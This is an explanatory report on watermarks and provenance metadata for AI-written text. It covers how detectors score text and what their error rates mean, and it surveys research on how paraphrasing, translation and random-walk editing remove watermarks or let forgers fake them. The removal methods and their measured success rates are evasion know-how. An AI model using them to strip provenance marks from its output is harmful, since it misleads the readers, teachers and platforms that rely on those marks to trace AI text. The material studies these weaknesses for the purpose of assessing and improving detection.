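# How far watermarks and provenance data can identify AI-written text after editing

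## How AI text is marked, detected and edited

A text watermark is a statistical pattern in the word choices of a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The model's provider uses a secret key to create the pattern, which readers cannot see but anyone with the key can test for. Google has watermarked the text of its Gemini models since 2024, and Anthropic announced in August 2026 that its Claude models would follow, according to *LLM watermarks will be everywhere soon. Here's what you need to know* (Bergmann, 2026). That October, OpenAI announced a watermark for ChatGPT text in the European Union. The timing has much to do with EU law, which now requires providers to mark generated text in a machine-readable form.

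Before using AI text, people often cut it, reword it, translate it or paste it into their own work, and most of these changes destroy part of the watermark's pattern. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* describes text watermarking and detection as "early technologies with significant limitations". The way a model writes helps explain these limitations.

### Choosing the next word

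A language model writes one token at a time. A token is a word or part of a word, and a typical vocabulary holds 50,000 tokens or more (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023, *A Watermark for Large Language Models*). At each step the model gives every token in the vocabulary a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. The probability of a token with score *l* is exp(*l*) divided by the sum of the exponentials of all the tokens' scores. The software then usually draws one token at random using those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Because the draw is random, the same question can produce differently worded answers.

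Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of a sentence that starts "The weather today was cold and". A model would hardly ever continue with "sugary", but "overcast" and "grey" both fit, and most readers would not care which it chose. Ordinarily a random number determines the choice, but with a watermark it depends on the key and a few of the preceding tokens (the number of tokens used is the context width). Someone with the key can later work out which words it favoured at each position and count how often the text uses them.

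A single word choice that matches a watermark's key could easily be chance. Every's *Claude's Text Watermarking, Explained* (2026) gives the example of a 55-word paragraph in which the writer could have swapped eight words for similar ones. Four of the eight match the key in the ordinary version, and seven match in the watermarked version. If each choice has an even chance of matching, seven or more matches out of eight occur by luck about 3.5% of the time, so they are only weak evidence of a watermark. Detectors need long passages because the same proportion of matches in ten times as much text, 70 out of 80, would occur by luck only about once in 600 billion tries.

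Besides enough length, detection requires that the model had a real choice of words. The usual measure of that choice is entropy, which for a single step is −Σ *p* log₂ *p*, summed over the possible tokens. Two equally likely words give one bit. If one of them has a 99% chance, the figure falls to about 0.08 bits, and the key can have almost no effect on which word appears. Kirchenbauer and colleagues give two examples of low entropy: "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog" and a standard line of code that adds up a list. A person and a model would continue these in the same way, and a watermark that forced a different continuation would spoil the text. Most of the undetected passages in their experiments were of this sort, such as near-copies of memorised articles and templated strings of dates and times. Mathematics, code and short factual answers have the same problem, as does proofreading,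 where nearly all the words come from the person who wrote the draft.

Some watermarks raise the model's probability of choosing the favoured words. Others are distortion-free, meaning that the probabilities stay the same when averaged over all possible keys. A word that had a 70% chance before watermarking is still chosen about 70% of the time across those keys. *SoK*, a survey of watermarking research (Zhao, Gunn and colleagues, 2024), points out that this guarantee covers only a single response. Across many responses, a distortion-free watermark can still reduce variety, for instance because the same key and preceding words keep leading to the same choice.

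### Watermarks, classifiers and metadata

The provider has to add a watermark when the model writes the text and later make it possible to check for it, because the check requires the provider's key. The provider can publish the key or run the check itself as a service. The check covers only that provider's key, so a test for Claude's watermark cannot detect text from Gemini.

A watermark can offer unusual protection against false alarms. Zhao and colleagues define its false positive rate as a limit that must hold for *any* fixed text, where the randomness comes from the choice of key. Because the key is chosen without reference to a student's essay, a plain or odd writing style should not affect the risk of a false alarm. Implementation can weaken this protection. Kirchenbauer and colleagues warn that a human text could trigger a false alarm if it repeats a phrase that happens to match the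 watermark, unless the detector counts that phrase only once.

An AI-text classifier guesses from style whether AI wrote a text, so it needs neither a key nor the provider's help. Perrone and Romano (2026) describe several families in *ARB*, a benchmark for such tools. Some classifiers learn from labelled examples of human and AI writing. Others measure how predictable each word is to a reference model. A newer group asks a language model to rewrite the passage and measures how much changes, because models tend to alter AI text less than human text. Classifiers are far more widely usable than watermarks because they can be run on text from any source. However, no theory limits their errors. Zhao and colleagues note that the error rates come only from tests on limited datasets, typically don't go below one in a thousand, and may not carry over to unfamiliar kinds of writing. OpenAI withdrew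 its own classifier because of low accuracy.

Provenance metadata is signed information about a file's origin that software attaches to the file. The main standard is C2PA, named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. A reader's software can use the signature to verify who issued the record, which is stronger evidence than a statistical score, but only if the record is still intact when the file arrives. According to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, a watermark stays with copied text, whereas converting a file's format, re-saving it or taking a screenshot can strip its metadata. Text copied out of a signed document also loses the signature.

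Whichever method a checker uses, a negative result doesn't show that a human wrote the text. A positive result can also mislead, because Claude's watermark may appear on a person's own essay after Claude has translated or heavily revised it. The detector cannot distinguish that essay from one Claude wrote from scratch.

### Reading the error rates

Watermark detectors usually produce a score. The score's p-value is the chance that a text written without knowledge of the key would score at least as high. The 3.5% in the eight-word example is a p-value. The chance that the text is unmarked is a different quantity, which also depends on how common marked texts are.

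To get a yes or no, the operator sets a threshold. The false positive rate is the share of unmarked texts (or, for a classifier, human-written texts) that score above it. The detection rate is the share of marked or AI-written texts that score above it. Raising the threshold lowers both rates, so a detection rate means little unless the false positive rate is reported with it.

Many papers instead report a single number, the AUC or AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". It is the chance that a randomly chosen marked text outscores a randomly chosen unmarked one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect separation. A detector can have a high AUC and still be close to useless at a strict threshold. If every marked text outscores exactly 95% of the unmarked ones, the AUC is 0.95. But at a threshold that only 1% of unmarked texts pass, the detector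 catches none of the marked texts, because the top 5% of unmarked texts all score higher than any marked one.

A detector can have a high AUC and still miss most of the texts it is meant to detect when the false positive rate is kept low. Perrone and Romano found that the classifier FastDetectGPT had an AUC of 0.990 on text that language models had written directly, and detected 91.2% of it at a 1% false positive rate. On human texts that a language model had rewritten, the AUC was still 0.874, but the detection rate fell to 30.8%. *A Practical Examination of AI-Generated Text Detectors for Large Language Models* (2024) reports a detector with an AUC of 0.89 on one task that detected less than 20% of the AI text at the same false positive rate. *Beyond Easy Wins* (2025) explains that the AUC weights all thresholds equally, including those with false positive rates that nobody would accept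 in practice.

To judge how far to trust a flag, a teacher or an editor needs to know the base rate, the share of checked texts that are marked, as well as the detection rate. Suppose a university checks 10,000 essays, of which 1,000 carry a watermark, with a detector whose false positive rate is 1%. The detection rates for this example come from OpenAI's published tests, as reported by Rijo (2026) in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*. They are about 80% for unedited passages of 200 tokens and 17% after someone has changed a quarter of the words.

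| Illustrative result for 10,000 essays | Unedited (80% detection) | Edited (17% detection) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct flags | 800 | 170 |
| False flags | 90 | 90 |
| Share of flags that are wrong | 10% | 35% |
| Marked essays missed | 200 | 830 |
| Share of unflagged essays that carry a mark | 2% | 9% |

The false flags stay at 90 in both columns because they come from the 9,000 unmarked essays, which haven't changed. Editing removes only correct flags, so a larger share of the remaining flags are wrong, about a third. A clean result after editing is also of little use, because it lowers the chance that an essay carries a mark only from one in ten to about one in twelve (last row).

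When fewer texts are marked, false flags make up a larger share of all flags. If only 100 of the 10,000 essays carried a mark, the detector would produce 80 correct flags and 99 false ones, even with no editing. A platform that screened a million unmarked posts at a 1% false positive rate would flag 10,000 of them. For this reason, *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025) argues that checks at this scale need extremely low false positive rates. The operator can achieve these by raising the detection threshold, but the detector then misses more edited text.

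### From copying to full paraphrase

Copying a text leaves its words unchanged, so the watermark remains, but the copy probably loses any metadata attached to the original file.

Trimming a text leaves the watermark's pattern intact in the remaining text but leaves less evidence for the detector. Rijo reports that in OpenAI's tests on psychology content, the detector found the watermark in about 95% of 400-token passages (some 300 words) and about 80% of 200-token passages.

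Replacing a word removes the watermark signal from that word and also disrupts detection for the next few words, because the detector uses it as part of their context. For example, if the context width is four and someone changes a quarter of the tokens at random, the chance that a given token and its four predecessors all survive is 0.75 to the fifth power, or about 24%. The remaining tokens match the key only by chance. Inserting or deleting words has a similar effect, and a shorter context width limits the damage.

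Mixing AI text with human text dilutes the pattern, even if the AI text itself is unchanged. If the earlier passage with 70 matches out of 80 is placed in a long human document with another 720 keyed choices, half of which match by chance, the total becomes 430 out of 800. The p-value rises from one in 600 billion to about 2%, so a detector with a 1% threshold misses it. Testing each stretch of the document separately would help, but every extra test adds another chance of a false alarm, so each test needs a stricter threshold.

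Translation replaces almost every token. The Decoder (2024) reported that an earlier, unreleased OpenAI watermark held up against minor changes but did poorly against translation and rewriting by another model. Every cites research in which translation sometimes reduced detection of three other watermarks to near random guessing. If a model that watermarks its output does the translation, the new text carries that model's watermark, even when a human wrote the original.

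A full paraphrase, by hand or with another model, rewords the whole text but keeps its content. Anthropic accepts that a complete rewrite removes Claude's watermark. Many paraphrases are less thorough, and Kirchenbauer and colleagues observe that a few untouched or half-changed sentences in a long essay can be enough for detection. The boundary between heavy substitution and full paraphrase is therefore blurry, so it helps to check how much of the wording changed when assessing any robustness claim.

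### Ordinary editors and adversaries

An ordinary editor who wants to improve or shorten a text, and may not know it has a watermark, can make the same edit as an adversary who wants to defeat the detector. But adversaries can also choose the most damaging edits, try several tools and, if they have access to the detector, keep editing until it no longer flags the text. Testing a detector with random word changes therefore gives some idea of how well it works after ordinary editing, but shows rather little about its performance against an adversary.

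No watermark survives every possible edit. Zhao and colleagues argue that an edit could replace the whole text with an unrelated one, and a detector that still flagged the result would flag human writing too. They still think fragile watermarks are useful, because most people probably won't try to remove them. For example, a company that wants to keep AI text out of its training data is mainly looking for text from people who have no reason to hide that it is AI-written.

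Removal means editing a marked text so that it passes as unmarked. Forgery means making text that the provider's model did not write carry the provider's watermark. A forger could use it to discredit a writer or to blame a company for vile text. The false positive rate does not cover forgery, because it describes texts written without regard to the key, and a forger sets out to produce text that matches the key.

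Making a watermark harder to remove can also make forgery easier. If a watermark survives small edits, someone can change a few words of a harmless marked answer to make it defamatory, and the detector will still link it to the provider. Zhao and colleagues propose using two separate tests. One tolerates edits and is used to detect AI involvement. The other requires an exact match with something the model produced, and only that test would count in deciding whether to hold the provider responsible.

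## The green-list watermark and the paraphrasing tests

Much of what researchers know about how editing affects watermarks comes from tests of one design, usually called the green-list watermark, which Kirchenbauer and colleagues published in January 2023. The arithmetic is simple enough to do by hand, and later papers routinely use the design as a baseline for their own.

### How the scheme marks and tests a text

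Before the model chooses a token, the software feeds the preceding token or tokens into a keyed function. The output looks random but is always the same for the same input. The software uses it to put a share γ of the vocabulary on a green list and the rest on a red list. The lists change with the context, so "grey" might be green after "cold and" but red after "warm and".

In the strictest version of the scheme, the model can never choose a red token. This makes detection very easy, but it may also prevent the model from writing "Obama" after "Barack".

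The practical version, which isn't distortion-free, adds a bonus, δ, to the score of every green token before the softmax. A bonus of 2 multiplies a token's weight by e², about 7.4. If two words are equally likely and only one is green, the bonus raises the green word's chance from 50% to 88%. If the red word starts at 99% and the green one at 1%, the green word still ends up with only about 7%. The bonus therefore has the most effect when several words are plausible.

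The detector needs the key but not the language model. It rebuilds the green list at each position, counts the tokens that are on it, and compares the count with what chance would give:

z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

G is the number of green tokens and T is the total number of tokens. The numerator is the number of green tokens minus the number expected by chance. The denominator is the standard deviation, the typical size of a chance fluctuation. With a threshold of z = 4, the test would wrongly flag about 3 in 100,000 unmarked texts.

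In the original tests, half the vocabulary was green and the bonus was 2. Marked passages of 200 tokens contained about 160 green tokens on average, compared with the 100 expected by chance, and 98.4% of the passages exceeded the threshold.

The formula also predicts the false positive rate fairly well in practice, though not for every variant. Luan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *VOW*, ran several detectors on a million unmarked web texts, with thresholds that should have produced 10 false alarms. The green-list version that uses one preceding token produced exactly 10, but a variant that uses four produced 136. A provider therefore has to measure the rate for its own detector as well as calculate it.

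### How much text the detector needs

If a quarter of the vocabulary is green at each step (γ = 0.25), a 200-token text would contain 50 green tokens on average by chance, with a standard deviation of about 6.1. If half the tokens are green, the surplus is 50 and z is about 8.2, far above any reasonable threshold.

If someone paraphrases the text and only a fifth of the surplus survives, it has 60 green tokens instead of 100, and z falls to about 1.6. About one in twenty unmarked texts would score that high, so the detector can't flag the paraphrase with any confidence.

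Some evidence is still there, because 30% of the tokens are green instead of 25%. In a longer text with the same slight lean, the surplus grows in proportion to T while the standard deviation grows only with its square root. The average score reaches 4 when

T = 4² × 0.25 × 0.75 / 0.05² = 1,200 tokens,

or some 900 words. The unedited text would have needed only 48 tokens. The required length rises with the square of the damage, so cutting the surplus to a fifth multiplies it by 25.

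Even at 1,200 tokens, the detector would catch only about half of such paraphrases, because their average z-score at that length equals the threshold of 4. Detecting 95% of them would take about 2,500 tokens. If the operator accepts a false positive rate of 1%, the threshold drops to 2.3, and about 400 tokens would be enough to detect half of them.

### Why context width matters

How much of the surplus survives depends partly on the context width, *h*, because each changed token also spoils the evidence of the next *h*. If an editor replaces tokens at random at a rate *r*, the share of the signal that survives is about

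(1 − r)^(h + 1).

With a quarter of the tokens replaced, this gives the earlier figure of 24% for a context width of 4, but 56% for a width of 1. In the 200-token example, z would fall from 8.2 to 1.9 with a width of 4 and to 4.6 with a width of 1, so only the watermark with the narrower context would still be detectable.

A narrow context makes the green lists easier to discover. When the list depends on a single preceding token, an outsider who collects enough of the model's output can notice which words follow which unusually often, and so learn the lists. Designers therefore have to trade resistance to editing against secrecy. The extreme case is a scheme with a width of zero, which uses one fixed green list everywhere. A token's evidence then doesn't depend on its neighbours, and 75% of the signal would survive in the example.

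The formula is only a rough guide to real editing. People tend to rework some sentences and leave others alone, and 50 changed tokens in one block damage the watermark less than 50 scattered ones, because each scattered change can also spoil the tokens after it. Some wide-context designs reduce this damage by letting just one of the preceding tokens determine the green list, so changing any of the others usually leaves the list unchanged.

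### The dispute of 2023

In their original paper, Kirchenbauer and colleagues estimated that removing the watermark from a long text would require changing roughly a quarter of its tokens or more. They based this on a 1,000-token example under the strict version of the scheme, in which every token starts out green. Even if an adversary who knew the lists changed 200 tokens in the most damaging way, 600 green tokens would remain and z would still be 6.3. But a text marked with the practical version starts with fewer green tokens, and a full paraphrase changes much more than a fifth of the wording.

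Two papers tested whether the watermark survives paraphrasing in March 2023. Krishna, Song and colleagues (2023), in *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense*, built DIPPER, a paraphrasing model with settings for how much of the wording to change and how much to reorder. They ran it once on watermarked passages of 300 tokens and fixed the false positive rate at 1%. For text from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, detection fell from 100% to 97% when DIPPER changed roughly 20% of the wording, to 86% at the 40% setting and to 69% at the 60% setting. Adding reordering at the 60% setting lowered it to 57%. Detection of text from a second model, OPT-13B, fell to 53%.

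The rewritten passages mostly kept their meaning. Krishna and colleagues counted meaning as roughly preserved if a paraphrase was as close to the original as two human translations of the same passage typically are to each other. Even with the heaviest rewriting, about 94% of passages met this standard.

Sadasivan and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, used the same paraphraser repeatedly, again on passages of about 300 tokens. After two rounds, the detection rate at a 1% false positive rate was below 50% in every setting they tried. Paraphrasing reduced quality somewhat more here. Human raters judged that 70% of the repeated paraphrases preserved the content well and 89% were well written.

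In June 2023, Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues replied in *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* that researchers should measure how much text a detector needs, not its detection rate at one fixed length. A paraphrase nearly always reuses some names, long words and phrases from the original, and each reused stretch carries a little of the signal. If the share of green tokens is even slightly above chance, a detector will find the excess in a long enough text.

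To test human paraphrasing, the researchers asked 14 graduate students with writing experience to remove the watermark while keeping the text's meaning and length. They offered gift certificates to the three best performers. The students weakened the watermark more than DIPPER or GPT-3.5, the model behind the early ChatGPT, and their versions scored well above the researchers' similarity threshold for an expert paraphrase. The detector still found the watermark after about 800 tokens on average, at a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000.

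These results are more compatible than they look. If 57% of 300-token paraphrases score above a threshold of 2.3, their average score must be about 2.5. Scores grow with the square root of length, so at 800 tokens the average would be about 4.1, close to the 4.3 needed for a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000. The match is partly luck, since the studies used different models and rewriters, but much of the apparent disagreement comes from the difference in text length.

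A school essay may be long enough to reach 800 tokens, or about 600 words, but most emails, reviews and social media posts aren't. More text also helps only if the rewrite leaves some lean towards green tokens.

Krishna and colleagues also proposed an alternative to watermarks. The provider would have to store everything its model writes, and a detector would compare suspect texts with the stored ones by meaning. With 15 million stored passages and a 1% false positive rate, this method found 97% of paraphrases in one collection and 80% in another. Kirchenbauer and colleagues confirmed that it matched or beat the watermark on paraphrased text, but it did worse when they inserted short AI-written passages into long human documents, because the surrounding human text makes the document less similar to the stored original. A watermark detector can reduce this problem by searching for the stretch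 of text with the highest score.

### More schemes and stronger rewriters

The 2023 tests mostly concerned one watermark on fairly weak models. *Watermark under Fire* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced WaterPark, a common platform with ten watermarks and twelve kinds of editing, and set the false positive rate at 1%. The table gives some of the results for the standard and fixed green lists. The OPT and Llama models continued web texts, while the Qwen model summarised the conclusions of research papers. For the translation test, a second model translated the text into French and back.

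| Scheme and model | Unedited | Synonyms | DIPPER, 40% setting | French and back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green list, OPT-1.3B | 99% | 100% | 86% | 65% |
| Green list, Llama 3 | 90% | 82% | 33% | 20% |
| Green list, Qwen2.5-14B | 99% | 89% | 49% | 22% |
| Fixed list, OPT-1.3B | 96% | 97% | 92% | 66% |
| Fixed list, Llama 3 | 81% | 75% | 63% | 34% |
| Fixed list, Qwen2.5-14B | 99% | 98% | 88% | 92% |

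Synonym substitution reduced detection only a little in most of these tests, while paraphrasing and translation reduced it a lot. The fixed list remained easier to detect after paraphrasing than the standard one on all three models, as their context widths would predict. Small changes to spelling can affect detection more than changes of wording, because they alter how the software splits a word into tokens. On the Qwen summaries, detection of the standard green list was 94% after contractions such as "I'm" replaced the full forms, but only 22% after random typing errors were added.

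The choice of model made as much difference as the choice of scheme. The same green list at the same paraphrasing setting gave 86% detection on OPT and 33% on Llama. Liang and colleagues explain that Llama, the newer model, is more certain of its next word, which leaves the watermark less room to influence the choice and makes the signal weaker even before paraphrasing. They also found weaker watermarks in answers to questions, which use fixed terms and expressions, than in summaries.

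The researchers conclude that the schemes rank consistently across models and datasets, but their translation results fit this poorly. One distortion-free scheme, which links each token to its position in the text, was detectable in 98% of translated Qwen summaries, 15% of translated OPT texts and 1% of translated Llama texts. The researchers attribute its weakness under translation to a detector that is sensitive to changes in length. A buyer who looked at only one of these tests could misjudge the scheme.

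WaterPark's main results assume that the person editing uses a weaker model than the one that wrote the text. When Liang and colleagues dropped this assumption and had ChatGPT rewrite 100 detectable texts per watermark, a single rewrite brought the detection rate below 30% for every watermark. A few more rewrites brought it below 15% for the more resilient ones. The researchers say such rewriting may fall outside the threat they set out to study. But anyone with a chatbot can now ask for it, including people who just want a smoother text.

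Luan and colleagues tested this case directly in 2026. Their paper is mainly about letting an organisation check a text for a watermark without showing the text to the provider, and they built their own version of the green list to do this. It detected 99.4% of unedited 200-token passages at a nominal false positive rate of 1 in 100,000. They then compared it with five other schemes on edited text, using a more lenient nominal rate of 1% for detectors with an adjustable rate.

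They first replaced 30% of the eligible words, such as nouns and verbs, with synonyms. With enough text, their own scheme, two green-list variants and a scheme with a learned detector each still detected more than 85% of the edited texts. Then they had GPT-3.5 and a much newer model, GPT-5.6 Luna, paraphrase the texts. Detection with their own scheme fell below 10% for every context width they tried, even though the texts in the comparison were around 500 to 1,000 tokens long. None of the six schemes' watermarks remained reliably detectable.

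The paraphrases changed the meaning only a little. On an automatic similarity scale where 1 means identical, the texts with synonyms scored about 0.94 and most of the paraphrases about 0.89. For most schemes, the rewritten texts were also slightly longer than the originals, so the detectors' failures were not due to shorter texts.

### Marking sentences instead of tokens

Because paraphrasing can change words while keeping meaning, sentence-level watermarks put the signal in the meaning. They use an embedding, a list of numbers that represents what a sentence is about. Sentences with similar meanings get similar numbers. In SemStamp, an early scheme of this kind, the previous sentence and the key determine which regions of the embedding space are green, and the model must write a next sentence that falls in one of them. Replacing a few words changes the sentence's embedding only slightly,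 so it usually stays in the same region.

*AliMark* (Li, Qu and colleagues, 2026) points out that this repeats the weakness of the original green list at a larger scale. Each sentence's mark depends on the sentence before it, so if a rewriter splits one sentence in two, the next one loses its mark as well. When the researchers had GPT-3.5 paraphrase 500 texts, the number of sentences changed in most of them. In one of their tests, SemStamp's detection rate at a 5% false positive rate fell from 91% to 22% after such a paraphrase. Deleting a fifth of the sentences at random, with no rewording, reduced it to about 50%.

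AliMark, their alternative, doesn't make one sentence's watermark depend on another sentence. The key contains a long secret sequence of zeros and ones, divided into blocks of, say, eight. A sentence's embedding also yields eight bits, each showing which side of a secret dividing line the sentence falls on. The model drafts 64 candidates for each new sentence, and the software keeps the one whose bits best match the next block. Often no candidate matches exactly, because eight bits have 256 possible combinations.

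To check a text, the detector extracts the bits of each sentence and looks for the best alignment with the secret sequence, much as a spelling checker lines up a misspelt word with the correct one. A missing sentence then removes only one block from the match instead of misaligning everything after it. The detector also tries joining each pair of neighbouring sentences, in case the rewriter split a sentence, and splitting each sentence, in case the rewriter joined two. It tries only one such change at a time, so it can't undo several.

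After GPT-3.5 paraphrased the texts, AliMark detected between 29% and 60% of them at a 1% false positive rate, depending on the model and the kind of text. The best earlier sentence-level scheme detected between 20% and 29%, and the standard green list at most 0.2%. AliMark was the strongest scheme in this comparison, but it still missed at least 40% of the paraphrased texts, and GPT-3.5 dates from 2022.

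Its robustness also takes extra computing. In one test, cutting the candidates per sentence from 64 to 8 lowered detection after a GPT-3.5 paraphrase from 67% to 30%, at a 5% false positive rate. Marked texts were about as predictable to a larger language model as unmarked ones, so the watermark did little harm to fluency by this common but crude measure.

### Why the headline results disagree

The main results on rewritten text are hard to compare directly because the studies differ in almost everything that affects detection. A dash marks a figure missing from a study's main results.

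| Study | Text length | False positive rate | Rewriter | Detected after rewriting | Meaning kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krishna and colleagues | 300 tokens | 1% | DIPPER, heaviest setting | 53–57% | About 94% by their measure |
| Sadasivan and colleagues | 300 tokens | 1% | DIPPER, two rounds | Below 50% | Well kept in 70%, according to raters |
| Kirchenbauer and colleagues | About 800 tokens | 1 in 100,000 | 14 graduate students | Usually | Above the level for an expert paraphrase |
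| Liang and colleagues | – | 1% | ChatGPT, one round | Below 30% for every scheme | – |
| Luan and colleagues | Around 500–1,000 tokens | 1% (nominal) | GPT-3.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna | Below 10% for their own scheme | Similarity about 0.89 |
| Li and colleagues | – | 1% | GPT-3.5 | 29–60% for AliMark | – |

Part of the disagreement is about which number to report. Kirchenbauer and colleagues summarised their machine-paraphrasing tests with the AUC, which stayed above 0.85 at 200 tokens. If the scores of marked and unmarked texts follow bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.85 corresponds to a detection rate of only about 20% at a 1% false positive rate, and an AUC of 0.9 corresponds to about 30%.

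Real scores can be worse than that. SimMark, another sentence-level scheme in the tests by Li and colleagues, had an AUC of 0.89 on web texts paraphrased by DIPPER, yet detected only 1.2% of them at a 1% false positive rate. Paraphrasing explains only part of this low rate, because SimMark detected just 14% of the unedited texts at the same threshold, despite an AUC of 0.986.

Text length and detection threshold can't explain all the variation in results. Luan and colleagues repeated the GPT-3.5 test with the same paraphrasing instructions, the same green-list settings and texts of similar length. Their AUC was below 0.8, whereas the 2023 study reported more than 0.85 at 200 tokens and more than 0.9 at 600. They used a different model to write the texts and a different set of questions, and OpenAI may have changed GPT-3.5 in the meantime. They don't claim to know which of these was responsible.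 The different model is a plausible cause, since the same watermark was much weaker on Llama than on OPT in the WaterPark tests.

The largest gap in detection rates is between two tests that look nearly identical. In both, researchers applied the standard green list to OPT-1.3B, paraphrased web texts with DIPPER and set the false positive rate at 1%. Liang and colleagues detected 86% of the texts at a moderate setting and 55% at a heavier one, while Li and colleagues detected 0.6%. A stronger DIPPER setting, shorter texts or a wider context could each explain some of the difference. The green list was also a baseline for a new scheme in the second test, and researchers usually tune their own method more carefully than the baselines. Results for a watermark are more convincing when they come from a group that designed neither it nor a rival.

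Human rewriting has been studied the least. The later comparisons used software to edit the texts, so the evidence on what a determined person can do still comes largely from those 14 students, who knew about the watermark and were trying to remove it. Neither their results nor the machine paraphrases show how much of the watermark survives when someone simply revises a draft until it sounds right.

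## The proofs that a watermark can or cannot survive editing

Experiments test particular watermarks against particular kinds of editing, so when one fails, a better design might still have survived. Theorists have looked for more general answers. Some have proved that an editor can remove any watermark, while others have built watermarks that provably survive editing. They can both be right because they make different assumptions about what the editor can do.

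### A random walk through good answers

In *Watermarks in the Sand*, Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023) call a watermark strong if nobody with realistic computing power can remove it without making the text significantly worse. A weak watermark only has to survive a specified set of changes, such as a limited number of word substitutions. They prove that strong watermarks are impossible under two assumptions. The result covers both secret-key watermarks and those that anyone can check, such as signatures embedded in text. It also holds when the editor doesn't know which scheme the provider uses.

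The proof starts from the observation that an editor doesn't have to preserve the text's meaning. A student who wants to hand in an AI-written essay would accept any other essay that would get the same grade. The proof assumes that the editor has a judge that can score how well a text answers the prompt, and that the editor can make small random changes that have a reasonable chance of keeping the quality at least as high. For example, the editor could blank out a few words and have a small language model fill the gap.

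The editor makes one such change and asks the judge whether the new version is at least as good as the original answer. If it is, the editor keeps it and makes another change. If not, the editor discards it and tries again. The text therefore takes a random walk among all the answers at least as good as the original.

If the walk can get from any of these answers to any other, and doesn't move between them in a fixed cycle, then after enough steps its position hardly depends on where it started. Mathematicians call this mixing. Neither the random changes nor the judge depends on the key, so after mixing the text hardly depends on it either. A detector that wrongly flags 1% of unmarked text, including human writing, will therefore flag the edited text only about 1% of the time.

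The main theorem puts the editor's chance of success at about (1 − false positive rate)/2, or 45% when the false positive rate is 10%. The chance is halved because the theorem assumes mixing only among texts of at least median quality, so it covers about half of the marked answers. A longer version extends the assumption to worse texts and raises the chance to nearly 1 minus the false positive rate, the highest possible. The number of attempts needed is proportional to the number of steps the walk takes to mix, divided by the chance that a random change preserves quality.

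### Whether real editors have these tools

Zhang and colleagues argue that a reliable judge is easy to find, because checking an answer is usually no harder than writing one. An editor could even ask the watermarked model to rate each version. But the proof assumes a perfect judge, and the one in their experiments missed repetition, punctuation mistakes and irrelevant phrases, so they had to add a grammar corrector or a second check by GPT-3.5. A judge can also miss factual errors, because a news report may read just as well after a random change replaces a correct figure with a wrong one. An editor who needs to keep the facts right therefore has a harder job than the theorem describes.

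Mixing is harder to verify. If the only route from one group of good answers to another leads through bad ones, the walk stays near its starting point. Zhang and colleagues accept that their assumption fails for some prompts, such as a set of equations with one solution and a fixed answer format, but reply that such answers can't carry a watermark either. That settles the case where only one answer is possible, but it doesn't show that the walk mixes quickly when the model has a choice. The theorem holds however many steps mixing takes.

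The researchers had Llama-2-7B continue news articles for 200 tokens with each of three watermarks, then used a smaller model, T5, to make the random changes. The average z-score fell from 6.2 to 1.6 for the standard green list, from 8.2 to 1.5 for the fixed list and from 3.5 to 0.7 for a distortion-free scheme. The researchers stopped once the average p-value exceeded 0.05, so the results show that the watermarks weakened but don't show complete mixing. If the remaining scores vary as much as those of unmarked texts, about a quarter of the edited green-list texts would still score above the threshold for a 1% false positive rate.

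GPT-4 compared the texts before and after editing on a scale from −1 to 1, where −1 means a strong preference for the original. The averages were between −0.07 and −0.09. This suggests little loss of quality, but the scale counts a slight preference as zero, and the averages cover only texts on which the attack succeeded.

The researchers also say that the editing model can be weaker than the watermarked model. Otherwise, someone with an equally good model without a watermark could just use that. To test this, they had T5 write 40 continuations by itself, and GPT-4 strongly preferred the watermarked text every time, so T5 couldn't have produced the articles alone. But GPT-3.5, which they used for some of the checking, was more capable than Llama-2-7B and could have written them. The experiment shows that a weak model can remove a watermark when a capable model checks its edits. It gives less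 evidence about cases where the checking model is also weaker than the watermarked model.

Zhang and colleagues expect better models to help the editor further, because a user's instructions can leave such a model with too few acceptable answers to add a watermark. In their thought experiment, a prompt has a million good answers, and the user adds an arbitrary mathematical condition on the text that, on average, only one in a million answers meets. A model that could follow this instruction would have about one acceptable answer left, and so no freedom to add a watermark. The models of 2023 couldn't follow such an instruction.

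### When the editor keeps the meaning

In *Fragile by Design* (2025), Falahati and Golab reached a similar conclusion for paraphrasing that does keep the meaning. They describe watermarking as a game against a paraphraser and prove that, under idealised conditions, no watermark can be both robust and imperceptible. The intuition is that a perfect paraphraser would keep only the meaning and choose every word afresh. A watermark could then survive only in the meaning itself, and putting it there would change what the text conveys. Sentence-level watermarks do this to some extent when they steer the model towards one sentence rather than another.

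The theorem doesn't strictly apply to real paraphrasers because they are imperfect. Falahati and Golab find that a watermark's robustness is still fragile against them, and propose measuring how much robustness it gains for a given change in meaning.

*Embarrassingly Simple Text Watermarks* (2023) contains an earlier theorem of this kind, that a single procedure can erase any reliable watermark that leaves the quality of the text almost unchanged. But Zhang and colleagues point out that the theorem assumes an editor who has unlimited computing time and can sample from the original model without the watermark. An editor with that access has no need to remove a watermark.

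### The total variation bound

*Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* uses the total variation distance, or TV, to set an upper limit on how well any detector can separate two kinds of text. TV is the largest difference between the probabilities that two sources, such as a model and human writers, give to the same set of texts. It is 0 if both sources produce every text equally often and 1 if they never produce the same text.

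The texts that a detector flags are one such set. At any threshold, the detection rate can therefore exceed the false positive rate by at most TV. Averaging this limit over all false positive rates gives a ceiling on the AUC:

AUC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

If the total variation distance (TV) between the distributions of AI and human text is 0.2, a detector's AUC can be at most 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.02 = 0.68. The best detector may not reach that limit, but its AUC will be at least 0.60. With a false positive rate of 1%, no detector can catch more than 21% of the AI text, and catching 90% would require a TV of at least 0.89.

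The paper argues that total variation distance (TV) will shrink as models improve. Its evidence comes from artificial data and from four sizes of GPT-2. The researchers sorted all tokens into five groups, then compared the GPT-2 output with web text. The larger models' output was closer to the web text. But sorting tokens into so few groups hides many differences, so the true distances could be much larger and might not follow the same trend.

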